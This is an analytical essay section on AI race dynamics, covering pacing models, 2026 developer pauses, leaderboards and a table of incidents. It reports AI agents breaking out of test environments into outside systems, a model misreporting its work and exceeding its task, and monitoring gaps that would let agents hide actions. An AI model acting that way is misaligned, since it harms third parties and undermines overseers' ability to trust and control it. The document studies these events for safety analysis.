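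The states' choices depend on how bad they think losing control would be, and Roussel and colleagues believe that this perceived harm is rising. They point to warnings from researchers, the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The triple-risk paper, however, describes little concern in Washington about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A government with that attitude belongs in the top row, regardless of what its voters think.

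### A lead big enough to be useful

Aschenbrenner's plan requires a lead large enough to leave time for safety work. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a lead would endanger the state that held it. They adopt the assumptions of those who want to race: superintelligence would give the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

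On these assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival that saw the United States pulling ahead would expect to lose its ability to deter an attack. It might then strike American data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this:

- The rival doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to beat it.
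- The rival doesn't know how far the project has got. This would be hard to arrange, given the size of the data centres and the record of espionage. Even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union.
- The rival thinks it can still win. But that requires a close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

The last possibility is the strongest objection to the idea of a healthy lead. In the earlier example, a lead of 0.4 allowed the leader a care level of 0.5, but a lead that large might provoke an attack. The rival might tolerate a lead of 0.1, but the leader's care level would then be only 0.125.

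Katzke and Futerman add two dangers. First, a decisive advantage would probably have to come from a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and a sudden jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Second, even if the winner keeps control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Their care about technical safety wouldn't protect democracy from them.

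One of their examples shows why a state might race despite this. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States will then choose to build. But the 20% may depend on what the United States does. If American restraint, or an agreement that both sides could check, brought that chance below 10%, the same reasoning would favour holding back.

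They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps these last two numbers, but the text requires them this way round.) If $p$ is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint is the better choice when

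$$10p > 2p + (1-p), \quad \text{or } p > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

A state would need only slight confidence in its rival, so inspections could be far from perfect. But this assumes that mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50% confident. Somebody who thinks a race would be only moderately dangerous, or that restraint would sacrifice enormous benefits, has little reason to accept the lower threshold.

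These objections apply mainly to states. A company that overtakes a domestic competitor doesn't risk a missile strike, although it may still push both governments to hurry.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) draws on Katzke and Futerman's work but doesn't assume that governments understand the stakes. It argues from international politics, without a formal model. Its three risks are that the United States loses the race, that the race leads to war, and that humans lose control of AI. An attack by a rival is less certain in this account than in Katzke and Futerman's, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. An attack becomes more likely once a country can see its rival's systems improving themselves.

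It also argues that nobody is likely to carry out Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It would also have to care enough about safety to do this, because a lead would only give it the option of being careful.

The paper most directly challenges the first premise, arguing that there is little sign that China is racing to superintelligence. There is nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its own limits on selling advanced chips to China. Roussel and colleagues do mention an example popular with American sceptics of a pause, which is that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's roadmap is weak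 evidence of a government's plans, but it shows that some Chinese developers have the ambition. If Beijing isn't yet racing, an American effort to beat it to superintelligence could prompt it to start.

A weaker version of the first premise, that somebody will build superintelligence eventually, is harder to reject. The triple-risk paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It also predicts that better algorithms will make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. But the weaker version doesn't justify hurrying, because a few extra years for safety research could be valuable even if somebody does build it.

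A careful developer or state can also help without winning the race. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away methods that prevent that. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A laboratory may need to work near the frontier to discover comparable methods for AI, as Anthropic argued in 2023, but it can publish them even if another laboratory is ahead.

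## Whether a leader uses its lead to be careful

The case for putting a careful developer in front assumes that it will use its lead for safety. Armstrong and colleagues built this assumption into their model, where the leader takes as much care as it can without letting the runner-up overtake it. But a real company also earns money by being ahead, so it might prefer to keep its lead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily slow down. The paper appeared in September, soon after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to pace frontier development and the heads of several rival companies agreed. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their work on safety grounds, so the theory can now be compared with a few real cases.

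### A race against a safety threshold

In this model, each of two firms chooses at every moment how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1. The threshold stands for things like the state of alignment research, and neither firm can make it rise faster. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard depends on the size of the gap.

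Only the leader's capability affects the hazard, so the follower adds no risk until it draws level. While its lead lasts, the leader alone controls the danger, much as under the leader-determined rule, but here it does so through restraint rather than care. Even if the leader pauses, a frontier that is already too high stays dangerous until safety catches up.

If the firms' capabilities are $c_1$ and $c_2$, the first firm earns profits at the rate

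$$\exp(\alpha c_1 - \beta c_2), \quad \text{with } \alpha > \beta > 0.$$

Its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them. Both firms discount future profits at the rate $r$.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies in this game. In racing, both firms go at full speed forever. In pacing, they keep the frontier on the threshold, so it advances at speed $g$ and nobody is ever in danger. If one firm is ahead when pacing begins, it advances at $g$ while the other catches up at full speed, and then they continue together.

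### The price of slowing down

When a firm slows from full speed to the safe speed, the growth rate of its profits falls by $(1-g)\alpha$ if it slows down alone, but by only $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ if its rival slows down too.

In return, the firm escapes the hazard of racing. That hazard may climb as the race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard, written $h$ here. It is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as the real one. For two level firms on the threshold, per unit of current profit,

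$$\text{racing is worth } \frac{1}{r-\alpha+\beta+h} \quad \text{and pacing is worth } \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

Pacing is therefore better for both once $h$ exceeds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, which is what each loses when both slow down. The other cutoff is what one loses by slowing down alone.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Race; they can't keep up permanent pacing |
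| Between the two cutoffs | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pace; racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

When the hazard is low, it isn't worth slowing down to escape it, even if both firms share the slowdown. In the middle range, slowing down is worthwhile only if they share it. Above the upper cutoff, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

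Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by keeping in step with it. (In Gan's model, by contrast, laboratories responded to extra safety spending by racing harder.) A more dangerous technology also favours pacing, and greater patience can too. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as capability does at full speed.

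### What a pause buys

Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 1/2$, in which a developer loses 1.0 by slowing down alone and 0.5 if developers slow down together. They set the effective hazard at 0.9, between these two losses, so slowing down is worthwhile only if developers do it together.

The leader starts on the threshold at 0.2, and the follower starts at 0.1. If the leader slows to the safe speed and the follower doesn't, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. Until then the leader's profits stay flat, since its own progress and its rival's cancel out. With a discount rate of 3, this safe spell is worth

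$$\frac{1-e^{-3 \times 0.2}}{3} \approx 0.150$$

per unit of the leader's initial profit. The rest depends on what the two firms do once they are level.

| What the leader does | What happens next | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | The rival never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slows down | The rival draws level and both race | 0.3396 |
| Slows down | The rival draws level and both pace | 0.3699 |

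Fudenberg and Koh report the first two values, and their formulas give the third. In the middle row, the leader loses its lead, and the only benefit to the world is that the same dangerous race starts 0.2 units of time later. In the last row, the dangerous race never happens. The leader pauses in both cases, so whether the pause was worthwhile depends entirely on what its rival does.

The loss from slowing down alone is only 1.5%. A company that cared even a little about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else might accept that loss. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about that harm.

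Joint restraint can last when each firm threatens to race forever if the other exceeds the safe speed. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain permanent pacing from a level start if both firms would rather pace forever than race forever and the hazard never gets so high that a firm would not carry out the threat. A leader's pause can bring the firms level, but it can't make them expect restraint from each other afterwards, and in the middle range they could just as reasonably expect a race.

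A rival that overtakes a firm that has paused also has some reason to hold back, because it now determines how much danger there is and would lose everything in a disaster too. Fudenberg and Koh use this to put an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date, provided that safety advances at more than half of full speed and firms discount the future heavily enough.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead makes the leader more careful, because a lead is useful only for winning and the leader can give up whatever it doesn't need for that. Here the lead earns money all the time, so a bigger one can make the leader less willing to slow down, which is awkward for the race-ahead argument. With the numbers above, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead does better by racing than by slowing down at once, even if it is certain that joint pacing would follow. It would have to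 wait too long for the rival to catch up, and it would give up too valuable a lead.

But if the danger is great enough, a longer lead makes slowing down alone more attractive. At an effective hazard of 1.2, racing is worth 0.313 to the leader, while slowing down against a rival that always races is worth 0.322 with a lead of 0.1 and 0.332 with a lead of 0.5.

Firms can also wait too long to pause. In the worked example, the hazard rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold, and two firms that are level will keep racing if that distance is more than about 0.65. By that point a pause would give them only a 7% chance of getting back to safety without a disaster, so they prefer to take their profits while they can.

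### When rivals can't see each other's models

So far each firm has known exactly how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when a new model stays hidden for a fixed time $L$ before the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks a joint slowdown can then race unnoticed for that long and gain a lead of $(1-g)L$. Its rival can't win back this lead because both firms go at full speed once the rival notices.

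Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag, and above the upper cutoff they can sustain it however long the lag. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers as before, but with a hazard that jumps to 0.9 as soon as the frontier passes the threshold and stays there, the longest lag the firms can tolerate is 0.61 units of time. If the hazard jumps to 0.6 instead, the longest tolerable lag is only 0.09.

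These units don't correspond to a particular length of calendar time. For a firm that discounts at 10% a year, a discount rate of 3 per unit would make each unit 30 years long, and 0.61 units would be about 18 years. So the example indicates the direction of secrecy's effect, but not how much secrecy is tolerable. One remedy Fudenberg and Koh mention, having evaluators work inside the companies and report on unreleased models, would shorten the lag.

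This version of the model also assumes that an unreleased system creates no danger, which is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, a firm that secretly speeds up faces the risk before it earns anything from the system, so cheating is less tempting than in the model, but the firm's rival is also exposed to a danger it can't see.

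### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI accounts for most of the public record of stops and delays, all of it between July and November 2026.

| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that its earlier tests had missed | OpenAI developed new tests |
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI restored them case by case |
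| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The break-in, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in Astra | Training resumed after two weeks |
| Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent that got onto the internet during training | Training resumed on 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

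The first of these is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which explains that a model that can work for longer has more chances to do something nobody wanted. The step was fairly small because only a limited number of people inside the company were using the model.

The summer's main pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for achieving desired results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Many other jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure computers, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

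OpenAI continued other research and work on products for customers during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Fortune quotes outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in. That is very little for a company that was seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion by November, so the lost research time was probably the greater sacrifice.

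The second training pause came in September, after an agent found a gap in the filter that kept it off the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's promise not to resume until it had confirmed the repair and tried to break the system again. OpenAI also abandoned training of the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised what the agent did. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that the announcement came within hours of a separate disclosure that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites.

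This pause probably lasted less than 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account, gives 11 days, the time from the incident on 20 September to 1 October. But OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider pause afterwards.

Even if the shorter one lasted 11 days, OpenAI's two training pauses add up to only 25 days. If each day of pausing set OpenAI back by a full day, the delay would still be far less than the four to nine months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. OpenAI could therefore stop for this long without much risk of open-weight developers catching up. Anthropic was a much closer competitor, so a month's delay might matter there.

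In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses can only wait for safety to catch up at its usual speed. OpenAI instead used these stops to isolate its training systems and watch its agents more closely. Before restarting in October, it also set teams of agents to find ways out, then fixed the flaws they found. A short pause spent improving safety can make a lasting difference even if a rival catches up in the meantime, which is a better reason to stop than any in the model.

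OpenAI's motives for pausing training are also hard to judge. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company in that position has good commercial reasons to stop and fix things, whatever it thinks about global catastrophe. Both pauses followed failures, so they are much stronger evidence of how a leading developer reacts to a scare than that it would stop for a danger that had not yet appeared.

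Outsiders could check little of this as it happened. The Straits Times reported OpenAI's announcement that training had resumed on 23 October, more than three weeks after the restart. A competitor waiting for news before deciding whether to slow down would have had outdated information for most of that time. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had meanwhile found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

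### The release that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most interesting case because OpenAI shelved it over test results, not a break-in. The company had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes tests in which the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and went beyond its authorised task without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and that major developers rarely shelve a model on such grounds.

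The decision still came at the end of a bad summer. OpenAI announced it on 28 September, while its training pause was in force and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An assistant that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product, so customers might have complained about GPT-6.1 Astra even if nobody had worried about losing control of AI.

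OpenAI gave up less than the word "shelved" suggests. Customers waited two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October the shelved model would have come out, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It had also released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before it shelved the upgrade, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes a spokesperson promising more soon.

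Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Any lead OpenAI may have had over Anthropic at this point did not let it stop worrying about competition.

Withholding a release is also different from restraint as defined earlier, since the frontier includes models that nobody outside the developer has used. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers from a flawed product, but the model already existed, so OpenAI's most capable system was no less capable.

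### What Anthropic and Meta did

Anthropic paused some of its training environments in August. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian article relaying Axios's reporting, adds that the company later postponed a step in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, to strengthen its safety measures. The company also temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave its models internet access.

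Two leading companies may have each stopped some of their work in the same few months because both had similar accidents, which is a simpler explanation than the beginning of joint pacing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape from test environments, and that the Hugging Face incident led to a broader change of thinking in the laboratories about how to scale up safely. Either the accidents or the change of thinking could explain the pauses without one company having slowed down because the other did.

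Meta delayed one of its own models in 2026, but in August PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presented it as speeding up just as OpenAI slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this would not prove that a leader's pause is useless, because a follower goes at full speed until it catches up in both equilibria. The equilibria differ only in what the follower does after that, and a two-week pause is too short to find out.

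### Terms for pausing

Developers have also written down when they would stop. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff are expected to pause whatever a model is doing if monitoring raises a top-priority alarm and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. By November the company had a system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and it was asking for stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout its training. IT之家 reports that OpenAI admits this slows down releases. These terms depend on what OpenAI's own systems do, so they apply whether it is ahead or behind.

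Anthropic's February 2026 policy ties pausing to having a significant lead. This fits the company's reason for being at the frontier, since pausing with a careless rival close behind would soon put that rival ahead.

If two companies were level, neither would meet the lead condition, so neither would stop even if both were willing to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, lasting joint restraint begins when the firms are level, which is when such a policy gives neither of them a reason to start. A promise to pause if the nearest rivals verifiably pause too would fit that situation better. The lead condition is better suited to dangers above the model's upper cutoff, where a longer lead makes it more worthwhile to slow down alone.

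A lead doesn't necessarily make anyone more cautious. Condon reports that President Trump, after agreeing with China's president to share information on AI dangers, ruled out "putting on brakes". He said America should preserve its large lead over China, and accused those who wanted a slowdown of trying to stop the country's progress because it was ahead.

### Models that may never come out

The next test of whether a leader uses its lead to be careful may be hard to observe, because some of the models involved might never reach the public. In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that their companies' unreleased models were better at mathematics, science and AI research than anything on the market, but also harder to control. Exame reported that people at the two companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories or stop training more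 advanced ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them. Neither company had committed to either course.

If the leading company stops training, the frontier stays where it is until another developer advances it. If the company keeps training but doesn't release its best models, the frontier can keep advancing, and competitors know less about how far it has gone. They may then assume the leader is far ahead and speed up. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove its risks.

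## Who is at the frontier, and whose systems have caused incidents

Watching the leading AI developer requires knowing which company it is, and for about a year that was easy. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led Epoch AI's capability index until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024. The second-longest stay at the top, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

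### How big the lead is

Some of those 17 changes were between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o3-pro replaced o3. Globaia, a website that tracks the same index, counts only 12 changes from one laboratory to another, over a slightly longer period. One company can also keep the lead through several changes of model. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI had the best released model from August 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days in November and December when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

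When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model scored 161.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3. Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so OpenAI's lead amounted to roughly a week of progress. We can't tell from the index which model was better, because the uncertainty range around each score is 11 or 12 points wide, which is nearly a year of progress. The frontier moves by less than two points in seven weeks, so measurement error could also account for some of the 17 changes.

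The uncertainty comes from how Epoch AI builds the index. It fits one statistical model to the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests), and new results can shift the scores of older AI models. Some results come from developers, who may publish only their best ones. Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent rankings to limit this bias, but developers can still tune their models to well-known benchmarks.

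How often first place changes also depends on release dates. Suppose three equally capable companies each release a better model every 21 weeks, at evenly spaced times. First place would then change every seven weeks, even though no company ever had better technology than the others. The observed turnover is about what we'd expect from closely matched companies.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a company leading by about a week would have almost no room for caution unless the companies hardly minded losing to each other.

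### Different tests, different leaders

Another well-known ranking had a different leader from Epoch AI's that June. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranks them by giving equal weight to benchmarks of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which reproduces an earlier version of the ranking, shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 61.4 to 60.2 on 7 June. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 ahead by 0.4 points.

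The order on this second index has since changed quickly. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew level with Anthropic's best model, Artificial Analysis reported. On 27 October, Anthropic was one point ahead of OpenAI, and Google was eight points behind in third place. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken it back by 13 November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

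After these changes, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 62. But the blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, it ties Astra at 62. At the maximum setting, each task costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Most customers wouldn't pay that, but a government or a criminal group might, so the maximum setting is more relevant for judging danger.

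Results differ again on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The table uses late November results from ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, and earlier November scores from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The two Hindustan Times rows predate GPT-6.2 Astra and compare only three companies.

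| Measure | First | Best model from another company |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, mixed tasks | Anthropic, 65 | OpenAI, 62 |
| Arena, general use | Google, 1527 | Meta, 1512 |
| Arena, building web pages | Anthropic, 1822 | Google, 1769 |
| FrontierSWE v2, software engineering | Anthropic, 69.9% | OpenAI, 65.5% |
| AutomationBench, business tasks | Google, 53.9% | Anthropic, 51.4% |

OpenAI has no model in Arena's general top ten, and Fable 5.2 is eighth, but the differences are small. On the usual scale for such ratings, the 25-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 means voters would prefer Gemini about 54% of the time. ITHome notes that the votes reflect users' preferences and don't measure ability directly.

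OpenAI leads on other benchmarks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 specialised tasks, though they found it weak at software engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that OpenAI's model was scored on all 122 tasks but Anthropic's on only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a substitute model had been used.

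Fable passes some sensitive requests to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this affected about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5. Fable's score therefore partly reflects its safeguards, and the underlying model may be more capable than the ranking suggests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same model, and that only vetted organisations can use the Mythos version for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. OpenAI similarly limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers. Public rankings are therefore least informative about hacking and biology, where a regulator would most want to know who is ahead.

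Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each come first on at least one of these measures, and Meta is close behind on some, so there is a leading group rather than a single leader. The size of that group depends on the cutoff. In July, six laboratories had a model that scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, when the best model scored about 60.

### Models that only their developers can use

These rankings cover models that outsiders can test. The OpenAI and Anthropic employees who described stronger unreleased models gave no figure for the difference.

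An older case gives some idea of its size. Epoch AI's records date OpenAI's announcement of o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, almost four months later. For the last 16 days of that wait, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place with 144.6 points, although o3 would score 147.1. Anyone relying on the public ranking would have watched Google while OpenAI probably had the stronger system. (The version that OpenAI released may have differed from the one it had announced.)

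More recent cases point to gaps of about two months. OpenAI had tested and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by 28 September 2026, 50 days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April, before its public release.

Each of these gaps is at least as long as the typical seven-week stay at the top, so the company with the best system may not be the one with the best product. The estimates are minimums because they start when the public heard about a model, not when the company first had it working. They also cover only models that companies chose to discuss or that somebody leaked.

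### The United States and China

It is clearer which country leads than which company does, because an American company comes first on every measure above. It is harder to say how far ahead the United States is.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 explains that the answer depends on how the gap is defined. Measuring from when an American company first reached the Chinese model's level tends to understate the gap, while measuring from when the Americans were last below that level overstates it. Scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each side and compare the trends.

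Epoch AI's table allows a rough comparison of all three methods for Qwen3.7-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in May 2026. It was the best Chinese model in the table, with 153.2 points. The third method is to divide the gap in points by 14, the number of points the frontier gains each year.

| Method | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First American model above it | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.0 months |
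| Last American leader below it | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 7.4 months |
| Points behind the best American model | 8.1 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.9 months |

All three estimates are close to half a year. But the uncertainty range for Qwen3.7-Max's score spans about eight months of progress, so the methods agree more closely than such imprecise data would lead us to expect.

Newer results differ more on how far Chinese models trail the best ones. When Artificial Analysis switched in October to a version of its index with mostly private test questions, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, widened from 3 points to 12. If the private questions caused the change, the earlier public ones had made Chinese models look closer than they were. Yet Raschka estimated that the same model was only about three months behind. On Arena, the best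 Chinese model ranked 22nd for general use but ninth for building web pages, where it was statistically tied with GPT-6 Astra.

Chinese companies were probably three to nine months behind at the end of 2026, and closer in some fields. None of these estimates would reveal a secret government project on either side, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

The gap between countries is therefore many times larger than the gap between the top American companies. Assuming a leader is reasonable in a model of a race between two countries, but probably not in a model of a race between companies.

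### The incidents of 2026

Rival accounts of how developers' caution affects global risk predict different sources of trouble. If only the leader's caution matters, trouble should come from the leader. If every developer near the front adds risk, it should come from several of them. If the least careful capable developer determines the risk, it should come mostly from careless followers. No catastrophe has occurred to test these predictions, but AI systems under test or in training reached outside parties without permission several times in 2026.

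The table lists these cases by developer. It ranks companies by the models they had released at the time, using both Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis where possible.

| Developer | Made public | Who or what its systems reached | Rank | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face | First or second | Break-in, followed by a training pause |
| OpenAI | September | US federal websites | First or second | Agents went beyond their instructions |
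| OpenAI | September | The live internet, during training | Joint first | A second training pause |
| OpenAI | By October | An Australian government website | First or second | A hack, for which OpenAI apologised |
| Anthropic | July | Three organisations | First or second | Unauthorised access |
| Anthropic | September | Another third party | First or second | Unauthorised access |
| Meta | August | Systems outside a contractor's test network | About fourth | Extent not public |
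| Not named | October | Several Indian organisations | Unknown | Confidential business records read |

Anthropic blamed its first three cases on failures of the test environment (Simmons, 2026, *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*). The tests went back to April, and one of the models involved was internal. Muncaster (2026) reported the fourth case on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) relays a Reuters report on the Indian and Australian cases.

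Google is missing from the table although it was near the frontier all year. It may have had no such incident, or had one that it didn't notice or publish. The AI companies behind the Indian cases are unknown, and Google could be one of them.

Taken at face value, the table fits a leading group better than a single leader. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was probably second on Artificial Analysis's index. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports scores that summer of 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Someone using that index to choose one company to watch would have missed the most serious incident of the year. Someone using Epoch AI's index would have watched OpenAI from April to June and missed Anthropic's early cases. Meta's models also got out, although Meta was probably not in the top three.

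The table also gives little support to the idea that careless followers cause most incidents, since it names neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese company. But there are reasons to doubt that the table is a fair sample.

The public record of incidents reflects openness as well as carelessness. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions, and that the AI companies had always been the ones to report them. A company that kept poor records or kept quiet would not appear. Leading companies also run more tests on more capable systems. Suppose that two developers are equally careful and one test in 100 goes wrong. If the first runs 1,000 tests and discloses 80% of its incidents, the public hears about eight. If the second runs 100 tests and discloses 20%, the expected number is 0.2. The first developer looks 40 times worse only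 because it runs more tests and discloses a larger share of its incidents.

Some of the incidents may also share a cause. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that Irregular, a security contractor, was testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and that some of its supposedly isolated networks were connected to the internet. In those cases, one supplier's mistake counts as an incident at several developers. The aggregation rules leave out suppliers because they count only the developers' own care. If three leading companies rely on the same contractor, the contractor's care could matter more than any one developer's, and making a single developer more careful would leave the other two exposed.

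Like most cyberattacks, these accidents were too small to show whose caution would determine whether a catastrophe happens. They are better evidence of how careful developers are. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that talk most about catastrophic risk, both failed to contain systems they were testing.

The table also leaves out deliberate misuse, where the least careful holder matters most. CERT-In's October report describes a second group of cases, in which criminals used freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. Attacks that used to take days took a few hours, and the attackers returned within days to victims who hadn't fully cleaned up. These criminals didn't need a leading company's newest model, and more careful testing at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have stopped them.

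## Rules and agreements aimed at the leading laboratories and states

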